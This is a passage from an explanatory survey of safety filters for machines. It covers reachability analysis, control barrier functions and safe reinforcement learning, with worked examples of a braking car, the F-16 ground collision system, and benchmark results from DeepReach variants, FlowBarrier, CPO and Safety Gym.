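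Alternatively, a designer can ask for both guarantees from the start. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), an overview of the field, builds on the reach-avoid set, which contains the states from which the system can reach a target without breaking any constraint on the way. Borquez, Peng and Bansal (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems*, extend both this set and the safety filter to machines that switch between modes, such as a legged robot with several gaits. Their filter has to check the choice of mode as well as the continuous input, because a jump that begins at the wrong moment may cause a collision that no later input can prevent. They tested the approach on a real four-legged robot.

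### A filter in service on the F-16

The F-16 fighter has a safety filter, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, for when a working aircraft is about to fly into the ground, typically because the pilot has lost consciousness or lost track of the terrain. The monitor repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now, and compares this path with a stored terrain map. The fallback policy is a single manoeuvre, rolling upright and pulling up hard. The intervention rule starts the manoeuvre when the predicted path is about to come too close to the ground.

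The rule is deliberately close to the least restrictive one. Fighter pilots fly low and fast on purpose, so a system that took the controls whenever the ground was near would be unusable. The developers, including NASA and the US Air Force's research laboratory, therefore ranked doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second, and preventing collisions third.

The US Air Force began fielding the system on its F-16s in 2014 and has credited it with saving several pilots, including one who had blacked out in a high-g turn. These saves are good evidence that the fallback policy works, but counting them leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent.

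The F-16 only has to simulate one manoeuvre from its current state, which takes far less computation than finding a value function for every possible state. But it gives up part of the largest safe set. In a narrow valley, a hard turn might save an aircraft that can no longer climb over the ridge ahead, but a system that can only pull up has to act before that point. For the car, the two approaches give the same result because full braking is the best any controller could do.

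### Why the computation gets out of hand

The grid method needs a value at every combination of the quantities in the state. With 100 points for each quantity, the braking car needs 100² = 10,000 values, which a computer can easily handle. *HJ-Gauss* (Molu, Renganathan and Cho, 2026) notes that a system with six quantities needs 10¹². At eight bytes per value, that is eight terabytes for a single moment, and every further quantity multiplies it by 100. A free-flying rigid body has twelve quantities, not counting any moving obstacles. Graphics processors speed up the calculation but don't reduce the number of values. Kirchner and colleagues put the practical limit for vehicle problems at about four quantities.

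Researchers have found several ways round the grid, and each gives something up.

Some systems can be split into smaller ones that are solved separately. *Overapproximating Reachable Sets by Hamilton-Jacobi Projections* (Mitchell and Tomlin, 2002) uses lower-dimensional projections of the state to compute sets that contain the true reachable set. Relying on these sets is safe but may be much too cautious. Other decompositions are exact if the parts interact in the right way, and Li reports that they have made it feasible to analyze a ten-dimensional quadrotor.

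Analysing parts of a system separately can miss a danger when those parts share a resource. Suppose a car can avoid an obstacle ahead by braking and another to its side by steering. Two separate calculations will show that it can avoid each obstacle, but its tyres may not have enough grip to brake and steer that hard at the same time.

**Solving for one starting state at a time** Kirchner and colleagues wanted to find the flight conditions from which a helicopter can still land safely after its engine fails. Pilots use a chart of height against speed that marks the region to avoid. A helicopter in that region may be working normally, but if its engine failed, no sequence of control inputs could land it safely. Engineers establish the chart through flight tests, which are themselves dangerous.

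The helicopter model has six quantities in its state: two velocities, two positions, the rotor speed and the engine power. An earlier grid-based attempt used only two. Instead of filling a grid, Kirchner and colleagues take one starting condition, set the engine power to zero and search for a path that reaches the ground at no more than 8 feet per second vertically and 6 knots horizontally. If the search finds one, the starting condition is safe, and the path gives the pilot or autopilot a landing manoeuvre. If it finds none, a safe path may still exist, so the method tends to err on the side of caution. But the model includes no adversarial disturbance, so a gust during the descent could spoil a landing that the model predicts is safe.

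A related group of methods uses the Hopf formula to compute V at a single state. Molu and colleagues point out that this formula requires a convexity condition that most reachability problems violate.

**Training a neural network.** DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin introduced in 2021, replaces the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time and returns V. Training needs no examples of correct values. The computer picks random states and times, measures how far the network's output is from satisfying the equation there, and adjusts the network to reduce this error. Training begins with times close to the end, where V is nearly equal to ℓ, and gradually works backwards. The network doesn't have to grow exponentially with the dimension, but a small average error at the sampled points doesn't guarantee that the network's V has the right sign everywhere.

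Recent work has mostly tried to choose the training points better. One successor, MPC-guided DeepReach, simulates many possible control sequences to get rough estimates of V and also trains the network on them. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Park and Tu, 2026) proposes a simpler method, Steer2Reach, which uses the partly trained network to steer simulated paths, then trains it at the states those paths visit.

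Park and Tu compared the methods on five problems, using a single high-end graphics processor. For each method, they measured the overlap between the states that the network classified as safe and those from which its controller stayed safe in simulation. The table gives this overlap, as the share of states in either set that are in both, followed by the training time in minutes.

| Problem | Dimensions | Plain network | MPC-guided DeepReach | Steer2Reach |
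|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone between floor and ceiling | 2 | 83% (0.4) | 97% (1.3) | 97% (1.0) |
| Pursuit and evasion | 3 | 97% (1.1) | 99% (6.3) | 99% (3.2) |
| Small racing car | 7 | 70% (47) | 96% (306) | 74% (106) |
| Quadrotor | 13 | 91% (48) | 99% (118) | 95% (87) |
| Artificial test system | 40 | 0% (18) | 98% (83) | 99% (51) |

These figures are remarkable given that grid methods become impractical at about four to six dimensions. The number of dimensions is still a poor guide to difficulty, since Steer2Reach did far worse on the seven-dimensional car than on the forty-dimensional test system. Park and Tu suspect the cause is the car's equations, which divide by the speed and its square. Small errors in the simulated paths then grow quickly, and the network trains on states that the car would never visit.

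An overlap of 96 or 99 per cent doesn't guarantee safety. The figure doesn't distinguish between safe states that the network rejects and unsafe states that it accepts, and only the second kind causes crashes. In the problems with a disturbance, the simulated disturbance was the worst according to the network's own calculations, so a flaw in the network could also have made the test easier. The racing car and the quadrotor, the two problems closest to real machines with many dimensions, have no exact solution to compare with.

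The size of V can be wrong even where its sign is right. On the forty-dimensional system, MPC-guided DeepReach had an overlap of 98 per cent, but its relative error in V was 57 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for Steer2Reach. An error in size would not affect a filter that switches exactly at zero, but it would affect one that adds a margin of, say, half a metre, which requires V to be accurate in metres.

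Some researchers correct for a trained network's errors by testing it on sampled states and raising the threshold for "safe" above zero until the rate of false "safe" classifications falls to a chosen level, such as one in a thousand. The resulting guarantee is statistical and applies to states drawn the same way as the test states. A system that spends its time near the boundary may encounter these errors more often.

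**Sampling without a grid or a network.** Molu and colleagues add a little artificial blurring to the equation, then transform it approximately into the heat equation. The heat equation's solution at a point is an average over random points around it, so a computer can estimate V at a single state without storing its values at other states. The transformation depends on V itself, so the method starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the result settles.

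On pursuit games small enough to check against a grid solution, the average relative error was between 2 and 13 per cent, and each calculation took 14 to 24 seconds on an ordinary processor. The worst errors were much larger. In a game between two rockets, where capture meant coming within a distance of 1.5, V was off by about 0.9 to 1.0 at the worst point. The largest errors lay near part of the boundary, where a safety filter most depends on V being accurate.

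Molu and colleagues also ran a 45-dimensional game with fifteen players. The repeated calculation converged almost perfectly, but no grid solution exists to show that it converged to the right function. Their example of a predator attacking a flock of 100,000 starlings uses a separate value function for each of several smaller flocks, so it doesn't solve a single game with 100,000 players.

They derive a bound E on the total error of such estimates and propose three verdicts: safe if the estimate of V is above E, unsafe if it is below −E, and undetermined in between. The user can set the probability that no unsafe state is classified as safe. More samples and repetitions narrow the undetermined band, but the error from the approximate transformation remains however long the computation runs. A filter that treats every undetermined state as unsafe also excludes every safe state in that band.

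## Control barrier functions

A safety value function takes so much computation because it covers every state at once. Control barrier functions replace that computation with a local check. The designer proposes a function h of the state that is non-negative on some safe set. At each moment, the controller checks only how fast h is changing at the current state. If some permitted input always passes the check, the controller can keep the system in the set forever. Most of the work is then finding a suitable h.

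### From a boundary condition to a design tool

Ames and colleagues trace the idea to the 1940s, when the mathematician Mitio Nagumo worked out when a set is invariant. Let the safe set be all states with h ≥ 0, so that h = 0 on its edge. By Nagumo's theorem, the set is invariant exactly when h′ ≥ 0 at every state on the edge. A path can only leave through the edge, where h isn't falling. The theorem also requires the slope of h to be non-zero on the edge. For example, if x falls at a constant rate of 1 and h = x³, then h′ = −3x². At the edge, x = 0, the slope of h is zero and so is h′, so the condition h′ ≥ 0 holds, but x still falls below zero and leaves the safe set.

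In the 2000s Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie introduced barrier certificates to verify systems that mix continuous motion with sudden switches. A barrier certificate is a function B that is at most zero at every starting state, positive at every forbidden state, and never increasing along a path. If such a function exists, no path leads from a starting state to a forbidden one, so finding one proves the system is safe without computing any paths. But a certificate only confirms that a finished design is safe, and doesn't help a controller choose its inputs.

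Wieland and Allgöwer added the inputs in 2007, in the first definition of a control barrier function. They required that every state have some input with h′ ≥ 0. This is safe but far too strict, as the car and the wall show. In this section, let u be the car's acceleration, so that braking is negative and v′ = u on a flat road. The spare distance h = d − v²/(2a) then changes at the rate

h′ = −v − uv/a.

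For a moving car, this is negative unless u ≤ −a. A controller that must never let h decrease would therefore have to brake fully even when the wall is a kilometre away.

The version in use today comes from work that Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada began in 2014. It allows h to fall, but only slowly when h is small:

h′ ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. A function h is a control barrier function if, at every state in the safe set and in some region around it, at least one permitted input satisfies this condition. The 2014 paper used a function that grows to infinity at the edge of the safe set. Ames and colleagues now usually prefer h itself, because it is also defined outside the set, where a controller may need it after an unexpected disturbance.

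### Why h cannot become negative

The proof is short if α(h) = ch for some positive constant c. The condition is then h′ + ch ≥ 0. Multiplying by exp(ct), which is always positive, gives

(h exp(ct))′ = (h′ + ch) exp(ct) ≥ 0.

So h exp(ct) never decreases, and therefore h(t) ≥ h(0) exp(−ct). If h starts at zero or above, it stays there.

For other choices of α, Safari and Hoagg (2026), in *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control*, compare h with a quantity η that starts at the same value and falls as fast as the condition allows, so that η′ = −α(η). Since α(0) = 0, η stops falling if it ever reaches zero, and h can't drop below η. (This needs α to be reasonably smooth near zero.)

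Ames and colleagues also report a converse. If a safe set is closed and bounded, h has a non-zero slope along the set's edge, and some controller can keep the system in the set, then h satisfies the barrier condition there for some α. The condition therefore excludes no such set, but the theorem doesn't help a designer find one.

The choice of α determines how early the controller intervenes. For the car with α(h) = ch, the condition becomes

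u ≤ a(ch/v − 1).

The driver may not speed up once h is below v/c, the distance the car covers in 1/c seconds. At 20 m/s with a = 5 m/s², the stopping distance is 40 m, and this restriction begins 120 m from the wall for c = 0.25, 60 m for c = 1 and 45 m for c = 4. A small c gives gentle braking but restricts the driver when she is in no danger. As c grows, the rule approaches the least restrictive filter from reachability analysis.

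A large c also leaves less room for delay. With c = 20, the car may coast at 20 m/s with only 1 m to spare, but if the computer updates ten times a second, the car travels 2 m between updates. *Survey Paper on Control Barrier Functions* (Panja, 2024) lists this effect among the practical risks, because the proof requires the condition to hold at every moment, including between updates.

### Changing the input as little as possible

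If another controller or a human driver proposes an input u₀, the standard safety filter applies the input u that solves

minimize |u − u₀|² subject to h′ ≥ −α(h).

This is a quadratic program: it minimizes a quadratic expression under linear constraints. The constraint is linear in the input u if the state's velocity has the form f(x) + g(x)u, as it does for many machines. At the current state, h′ is then a constant plus a fixed multiple of each component of u. Li notes that a computer can solve such a program hundreds of times a second.

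For the car with α(h) = h, the filter passes on the driver's acceleration unless it exceeds a(h/v − 1). At 20 m/s with a = 5 this gives:

| Distance to the wall | Spare distance h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 40 m | 5 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20 m | 0 |
| 50 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² |

If the driver holds 20 m/s until she is 60 m from the wall and keeps trying to hold that speed, the filter brakes gently at first. Its braking builds over about four seconds to 4.7 m/s² and never reaches the full 5 m/s². The car ends up creeping towards the wall without touching it.

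When a system has more than one input, the filter changes only the part of the command that would violate the condition. For example, suppose a robot that can move in any direction is half a metre from a round pillar. If h is its distance from the pillar and α(h) = h, in metres and seconds, the condition limits its speed towards the pillar to 0.5 m/s. If a planner commands 1 m/s towards the pillar and 1 m/s sideways, the filter halves the speed towards the pillar and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

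### When the input does not appear in h′

The distance to the wall, h = d, fails as a barrier function for the car because its derivative, h′ = −v, does not contain the input. With α(d) = d, a car 10 m from the wall at 20 m/s violates the condition, and neither the brakes nor the accelerator can change this, because they affect v only over time. No other α would help, because a car that is touching the wall and still moving toward it has d = 0 and d′ < 0, which violates Nagumo's condition.

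The relative degree of a function is the number of times you must differentiate it with respect to time before the input appears. It is 2 for the distance d and 1 for d − v²/(2a). Most limits on a robot's position have relative degree 2, because motors produce forces, which affect acceleration, the second derivative of position.

A high-order barrier function deals with this by applying the barrier condition repeatedly. For the car, choose a positive constant p and define

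ψ = d′ + pd = pd − v.

As long as ψ ≥ 0, we have d′ ≥ −pd, and the proof above keeps d non-negative. So it is enough to keep ψ non-negative, and ψ′ = −pv − u does contain the input. Choosing another positive constant q and requiring ψ′ ≥ −qψ gives

u ≤ pqd − (p + q)v.

The guarantee covers only cars that start with d ≥ 0 and a speed of at most pd, so that ψ ≥ 0. Ames and colleagues describe this linear version for any relative degree and call the functions exponential control barrier functions. Panja gives the general version, in which other increasing functions replace multiplication by p and q.

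If the car always accelerates as much as this rule permits, d follows the trolley's spring-and-damper equation with a damping ratio of at least 1. Ames and colleagues therefore require the controller's decay rates to be real numbers, which rules out oscillation. Any overshoot here is a collision, whereas the trolley could overshoot its mark by a few metres without harm.

Ames and colleagues use the method to make a simulated two-legged robot walk across stepping stones. The foot has to be on the stone only at the end of each step, so this requirement isn't yet a barrier condition. They turn it into one by drawing two circles and keeping the swinging foot inside one and outside the other throughout the step. Any path that obeys both limits ends on the stone. Both limits apply to the foot's position, so they have relative degree 2.

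### No permitted action

The derivation of the high-order rule doesn't account for the limit on braking. With p = q = 1, the rule becomes u ≤ d − 2v. At 40 m and 20 m/s it allows the car to coast, although a car with maximum braking a = 5 m/s² must brake fully at once to stop in time. If the car brakes only as much as the rule requires, the required braking reaches 7.4 m/s² one second later. This exceeds what the brakes can deliver, so the quadratic program has no solution within the input limits and the proof no longer applies.

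The designer can avoid this by choosing a smaller p. The rule requires the most braking on the edge of its safe set, where v = pd and the required braking is p²d. If the car may start up to 100 m away, p can be at most √(5/100), or about 0.22. The rule then always has a solution, but it permits only 22 m/s at 100 m and 2.2 m/s at 10 m, although the brakes could stop the car from 31.6 m/s and 10 m/s at those distances. By contrast, d − v²/(2a) includes the braking limit a, and full braking always passes the check because it makes h′ zero.

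Limits can also conflict. If a lorry is following the car closely, a barrier function for the wall may require braking at 3 m/s² or more while one for the lorry allows at most 1 m/s². No input then satisfies both limits, even though each can be satisfied on its own. Li considers this one of the main weaknesses of the approach, since designers often check each barrier function separately and have few tools for checking them together.

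### Finding a valid function

There is no general recipe for finding a control barrier function, but there are several methods, and each works for some systems.

One way to construct a control barrier function starts from an emergency manoeuvre. Ames and colleagues define h(x) as the smallest safety margin that would occur if the system began the manoeuvre in state x and continued it forever. If the manoeuvre is full braking and the margin is the distance to a wall, then h = d − v²/(2a), where d is the current distance, v is the speed and a is the braking deceleration. Under mild conditions h is a valid control barrier function, because the manoeuvre is always a permitted input. The F-16's ground collision system works on the same principle, but a barrier filter can start correcting the pilot earlier and more gently. A poor choice of manoeuvre gives a small safe set. When h has no formula,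 a computer must simulate the manoeuvre and calculate how h changes with each state variable, which becomes slow when there are many variables.

For systems whose equations are polynomials, a computer can search for a polynomial h. It must show that certain expressions are never negative, which it does by writing them as sums of squares. The full search is too hard to solve in one go because some of the unknowns multiply each other, so the usual procedure fixes half of them, solves for the rest, and then swaps. Ames and colleagues report that engineers have found barrier functions for lane keeping and adaptive cruise control this way. Safari and Hoagg point out that the method is limited to small systems or special kinds of equations.

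Other researchers fit barrier functions to data, with or without equations of motion. When a system's state has few variables, reachability analysis can supply the function.

### Barrier functions and reachability compared

The safe set of any valid barrier function lies inside the largest safe set, because the barrier condition guarantees that a controller can keep the system in the function's set forever. That set may be much smaller than the largest one, as it is for the car's high-order rule. A designer accepts a smaller set because she then has to prove the condition only on a set she chooses.

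The safety value function V over an unlimited time horizon is almost a control barrier function. Under the best input V doesn't fall, so the condition holds for any α, and the set where V is non-negative is as large as possible. For the braking car the two functions are the same. In general, though, V can have creases where it has no gradient, which leaves the quadratic program's constraint undefined there. Li proposes V as a candidate barrier function but leaves this smoothness problem open.

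Control barrier-value functions, which Jason Choi and colleagues introduced in 2021, build the barrier condition into the reachability calculation. The method multiplies the margin at time t by exp(ct) before taking the smallest value along the path. Because this factor is positive, it doesn't change the margin's sign, so the resulting function h still marks out the largest safe set. Wherever h is differentiable, it also satisfies h′ ≥ −ch under the best input and the worst disturbance. The designer gets both the full safe set from reachability and the gradual braking of a barrier filter. But the designer still has to solve the equation over the whole state space, so the method has the same limit as reachability on the number of quantities it can handle.

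Li compared the two approaches in 2021. The experiment was a single simulated task, in which a vehicle moving at constant speed had to steer round a circular obstacle to a goal on the other side. Both controllers reached the goal without a collision. Li left out disturbances because the classical barrier condition doesn't allow for them, and gave no measured computing times. The more useful part is a set of ratings drawn from the literature:

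| | Reachability | Barrier functions |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | nonlinear, with bounded disturbances | those whose velocity is linear in the input |
| Quantities in the state | 4 to 5 | many more |
| Computing time | seconds to hours, usually in advance | milliseconds, during operation |
| Difficulty of design | low | high, above all for a high relative degree |
| Is there always a permitted action? | not an issue | not guaranteed |
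| Causes of excess caution | badly chosen disturbance bounds | the choice of function, its tuning, disturbance bounds |

The ratings for size and speed slightly overstate the advantages of barrier functions, because they cover only running the filter once h is known. Finding h can be as hard as the reachability calculation. The limit of four or five quantities also applies only to grid methods. Li found that both approaches need full knowledge of the obstacles and usually an accurate model of the system.

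### Getting stuck

A barrier filter can keep a robot safe and still prevent it from ever finishing its task. Many designs combine safety and task completion in one quadratic program. The controller solves for a small input that satisfies the barrier condition and also makes a Lyapunov function V fall at a given rate. It can relax the Lyapunov condition, with a penalty, but must always satisfy the barrier condition.

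Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, found that such a controller can come to rest at the wrong place, and that a small push may not free it. Their robot can move in any direction. Its target is the point (0, 0), and there is a round obstacle of radius 1.5 centred on (0, 3). The Lyapunov function is

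V = 3x² + y²/2,

which counts a sideways error six times as heavily as an equal error in y. In their simulations, robots that approach the top of the obstacle stop at (0, 4.5) and stay there. Even a robot that starts at (4, 4), well away from the obstacle, fails to reach the target.

This happens because V is about 10 at (0, 4.5) and rises to just over 12 along the obstacle's edge in both directions before it starts to fall. If the robot is nudged to one side, the controller pushes it back. With equal weights on x and y, V would be higher at this point than anywhere else on the edge, and the slightest nudge would send the robot round the obstacle.

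The loop argument about the pillar left open the possibility that only a few starting points fail. Here a whole region of them does.

Reis and colleagues propose rotating V as the robot moves so that, near the obstacle, the direction in which V falls fastest never points straight into it. They prove that this leaves no resting points on the obstacle's edge, and in their simulations every robot reaches the target. They don't prove that the robot reaches the target from every starting point, and the loop argument suggests that it can't. All the robots begin with V in the same orientation, so if the controller is continuous, they still form an unbroken loop around the obstacle.

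Other work helps designers find unwanted resting points before they build anything. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) locates all possible resting points for a general class of systems and offers another modified program. In *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) study filters that correct an existing stabilizing controller, and show that the unwanted resting points are the solutions of an algebraic equation. They also find that such filters can make a system circle forever or drift off without limit, and give conditions that exclude both. Their examples include stable unwanted resting points in convex safe sets, which have no holes or dents. Such sets contain no obstacle to go round, so the loop argument can't explain every unwanted resting point.

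### When the model is wrong

The earlier car with weak brakes shows how a model error affects a barrier filter. The filter assumes a = 5 m/s², but the brakes deliver only 80 per cent of the deceleration it commands, up to a maximum of 4 m/s². The driver tries to hold 20 m/s, and the filter begins to brake 60 m from the wall. About 0.7 seconds later the car enters a state of inevitable failure, and it hits the wall at roughly 6.5 m/s. With the least restrictive filter and the same error, the car hit the wall at 8.9 m/s.

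Braking early therefore made the collision less severe but did not prevent it. A controller that detected the weak response during those 0.7 seconds could still have prevented it by braking fully, while the least restrictive filter had no such interval.

Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, cite similar problems in real systems. Small sensing errors took vehicles out of narrow lanes, and delays led to collisions between flying robots. Engineers usually add a buffer, but had no theory to tell them how large it should be. Kolathaya and Ames call a safe set input-to-state safe if, whenever a disturbance of size at most w is added to the input, the slightly larger set

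h ≥ −γ(w)

is invariant. The function γ increases with w and is zero when w is zero, so a small disturbance can only cause a small violation.

An ordinary safe controller needn't have this property. In their example the state x must stay at or below 2, and it obeys

x′ = −x + x²u.

With u = 0 the state decays to zero from any start between 0 and 2, so doing nothing is safe. If a disturbance of 1 is added to the input and x starts at 2, the equation becomes x′ = −x + x², and x grows to infinity in 0.7 seconds. Kolathaya and Ames add a term to the controller that raises h, and raises it more where the input has more effect on h. Here this gives u = −x². A disturbance of size w can then take x at most w²/4 above the limit of 2. That bound is cautious, since x doesn't cross 2 unless the disturbance exceeds 4.5.

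Xu and colleagues show that control barrier functions provide some robustness to model error even without such a repair. The barrier condition also holds just outside the safe set, so h rises there and a system pushed out moves back towards the set. If the model error shrinks to zero at the edge of the set, the set stays invariant. If the error doesn't vanish but is small enough, a larger set is stable instead, and its size grows with the error. The blow-up in the example is consistent with this result because the disturbance's effect on x′ was 4 at the limit, which isn't small.

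These results are useful only if the designer sets h = 0 some way before the real danger. If the designer knows a bound on the disturbance, the results give the size of this buffer. Without the buffer, the system may crash before it can return to the safe set. For the car, the larger set would contain states inside the wall, from which no controller can bring it back.

When a bound on the disturbance is known, we can also require the barrier condition to hold for every disturbance within it. For the weak brakes, this gives d − v²/8, the same cautious answer as reachability. Chai and Sanfelice (2020), in *Forward Invariance of Sets for Hybrid Dynamical Systems (Part II)*, extend this kind of guarantee to systems that also make sudden jumps. In one of their examples, the controller keeps a ball bouncing within a given range of heights even though its exact bounciness is unknown. Panja describes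 adaptive barrier functions, which require the system to stay safe while the controller updates its estimate of an unknown quantity, such as braking strength.

### Checking a whole predicted path

An ordinary barrier filter uses only the present state, so it will let a robot drive into a gap between obstacles where all it can do is stop. Safari and Hoagg address this, along with the problem of optimization programs that have no feasible solution, by applying the barrier condition to a predicted path instead of a single state.

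Their controller, FlowBarrier, keeps a plan of its inputs for the next few seconds and predicts the resulting path. Every point on that path must be safe, and the path must end in a backup set, a smaller set that some known controller can keep invariant. In their example, the backup set consists of states from which the robot can brake to a stop in time, so its formula is the same as the car's. A single quadratic program chooses the current input and adjusts the plan.

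The program always has a solution, because the controller can let the prediction window shrink. If it can't find a better plan, it follows its current one, which is already known to be safe and ends in the backup set. Earlier methods also relied on a backup set, but they used a fixed controller to bring the robot there, which often made the safe set small.

Safari and Hoagg tested FlowBarrier on a simulated ground robot among 46 round obstacles. They used 100 pairs of start and goal positions, with 20 seconds for each run. They compared it with model predictive control, which recomputes an optimal plan at every step, and with a planner followed by either an ordinary barrier filter or a barrier filter with a fixed backup controller.

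| Method | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Broke a safety limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowBarrier | 88 | 12 | 0 |
| Model predictive control | 85 | 15 | 0 |
| Planner with ordinary barrier filter | 37 | 55 | 8 |
| Planner with backup barrier filter | 44 | 55 | 0 |

(The published counts for the backup filter add up to 99.) The ordinary filter's eight violations all occurred because its quadratic program had no solution, so input limits do cause failures in practice. Both filters also left the robot stuck in more than half of the runs, which suggests that combining a planner with a separate filter works poorly in crowded spaces. FlowBarrier's advantage over model predictive control is much less clear, since a difference of three runs in a hundred could easily be chance. A stronger point in its favor is that it needed the least computing time of the four methods.

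The test used a robot with four state variables, for which reachability analysis would also have worked. Safari and Hoagg expect their method to handle larger systems because the computation required grows only in proportion to the number of state variables. The method's guarantees assume exact knowledge of the robot and its surroundings. Safari and Hoagg leave disturbances, model errors and moving obstacles to future work.

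## Safe reinforcement learning

Reachability analysis and barrier functions both start from a model of the system, but reinforcement learning can produce a controller without one. The learner, or agent, tries actions and receives a numerical reward after each. It gradually adjusts its policy, the rule for choosing an action in each state, to increase the total reward. This suits tasks where behaviour is easier to score than to design, such as teaching a four-legged robot to run. But the agent learns by trial and error, and its errors may include the failures that the designer wants to prevent.

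*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, lists several definitions of "safe" that researchers have used. Some call an agent safe if it never enters states that people have labelled unsafe, others if all its mistakes are reversible, and others if its reward never drops during training. An agent could meet the last condition and still crash constantly if crashing earned enough reward.

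### Four requirements

A designer who knows exactly which states are forbidden can still specify safety in four different ways: a penalty for failing, a limit on the expected cost, a limit on the probability of ever failing, or no failure at any step.

The simplest way to discourage unsafe behavior is to penalize it. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points for taking a short route past a staircase, where it falls once in 1,000 trips, and 9 points for a longer route where it never falls. If it loses P points for each fall, the short route earns 10 − P/1,000 points on average, so the robot prefers it unless P is at least 1,000. Even a penalty of 500 would not change its choice. To choose P well, the designer has to know how often the robot falls, which is usually one of the things the robot is supposed to learn.

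Limiting the expected cost separates safety from the reward. The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and the probability of each next state given the present state and action. The constrained version adds a cost c, for instance 1 for every failure and 0 otherwise, and a limit d. The agent must maximize its expected reward using only policies that satisfy

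E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d.

E stands for the average over all the ways an episode (one run from start to finish) can go, and c₀, c₁ and so on are the costs at successive steps. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later costs count for less. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 500 counts less than a hundredth as much as a crash at the start. Ray and colleagues avoid this in their experiments by adding up the costs over an episode without discounting.

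A limit on an average can permit a lot of harm. One failure per 1,000 episodes means ten expected failures in 10,000 episodes. That may be acceptable for a robot that can get up after a fall, but not if the system can't recover from even one failure. If the episodes are independent, the chance of completing all 10,000 without a failure is about 1 in 22,000. An average also ignores how failures are distributed. An agent limited to an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode could take 25 in every episode, or take none in 39 episodes and spend all 1,000 steps of the fortieth in danger.

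A chance constraint limits the probability of ever failing. If a failure has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, the probability of failing in an episode equals its undiscounted expected cost, so a chance constraint differs from a limit on that expected cost only if it covers more than one episode. To keep the chance of any failure in 10,000 episodes below 1 in 1,000, the failure rate per episode has to be about 1 in 10 million. Testing alone can hardly establish such a low rate, since 95 per cent confidence would require about 30 million episodes without a failure.

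The strictest requirement is that no failure occurs at any step, which is the goal of reachability analysis and barrier functions. This requirement only makes sense when disturbances are bounded. If a gust of wind can have any strength, however improbable, no policy can guarantee that a drone stays in the air.

Ray and colleagues recommend constraints as the field's standard. They argue that engineers already write safety requirements this way, and that no one can work out the right penalty before training. Critics object that a designer can get a cost function wrong as easily as a reward function, so constraints only move the problem. Ray and colleagues reply that people can teach an agent costs as well as rewards, and that a rule such as not striking humans carries over between tasks. This reply seems right, but constraints don't help with a danger that nobody thought to include.

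### Constrained policy optimization

In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) aimed to keep an agent's policy within the cost limit throughout training, not only at the end. This is difficult because the data come from the current policy, but the limit has to hold for the next one.

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) runs the current policy for a while, records the rewards and costs, and uses them to estimate how a small change in the policy would affect the expected reward and the expected cost. It then makes the change with the highest estimated reward that keeps the estimated cost within the limit and the probabilities of actions close to those of the old policy. The requirement to stay close to the old policy defines a "trust region", within which the estimates should be reliable. Approximation errors can still produce a policy that breaks the limit,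 though the next ordinary update can sometimes correct this. If no change within the trust region would bring the estimated cost within the limit, CPO ignores the reward for that update and only reduces the cost.

Achiam and colleagues prove that the expected cost after an update is at most

d + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)²,

where δ is the size of the trust region. The number ε is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from following the new policy for one step and the old one afterwards.

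This bound can be very loose. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the added term is about 1,400ε. If no step costs more than 1, the discounted cost can't exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative unless ε is below about 0.07. The practical algorithm also replaces the exact calculation with approximations that the bound doesn't cover.

CPO still worked well in the 2017 experiments, all of them simulated. Agents had to run in a circle without leaving a narrower safe zone, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept violations close to the allowed limit in every task. Fixed penalties for violations did much worse. For a four-legged "ant", a penalty weight of 1 produced an agent that ignored the safe zone, and a weight of 5 produced one that never learned to earn any reward.

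Achiam and colleagues also tested a method that adjusts the penalty weight during training, raising it when the measured cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below. This is feedback control with the limit as its set point, and like the trolley, it can overshoot. The ant's cost stayed near the limit until about the 350th update, when the ant learned to run and its cost rose faster than the penalty.

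### What the Safety Gym experiments found

Two years later, Ray and colleagues tested these methods on harder problems in OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated environments. A robot must reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards, fragile vases and moving objects. The robot can be one of three types, including a four-legged one, and the layout changes every episode. The limit was an average of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode.

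The table averages results over all eighteen environments that contain hazards. PPO and TRPO are standard algorithms that ignore costs, and the "Lagrangian" versions add an adjustable penalty for them. All figures are percentages of PPO's.

| Method | Final reward | Final cost above the limit | Cost rate over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| TRPO | 109 | 113 | 100 |
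| CPO | 78 | 59 | 65 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24 | 2.6 | 24.5 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 33 | 1.8 | 26.5 |

This reversed the 2017 result. The adjustable penalties more or less enforced the limit, while CPO broke it in nearly every environment. Ray and colleagues blame CPO's approximation errors, which matter more in harder environments. They also left out a learned failure predictor used in the 2017 version of CPO, but CPO had nearly kept to its limits without the predictor in 2017. They tuned each method by hand and ran it only three times per environment, so the ranking is less certain than the size of the gap suggests.

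On the Doggo environments, the two Lagrangian methods earned 0 and 5 per cent of PPO's reward, so their agents stayed within the cost limit largely by achieving nothing. The limit also permits a great deal of unsafe behaviour. The simpler robots trained for 10 million steps, and one that met the limit exactly throughout would have spent 250,000 of those steps in unsafe contact with something.

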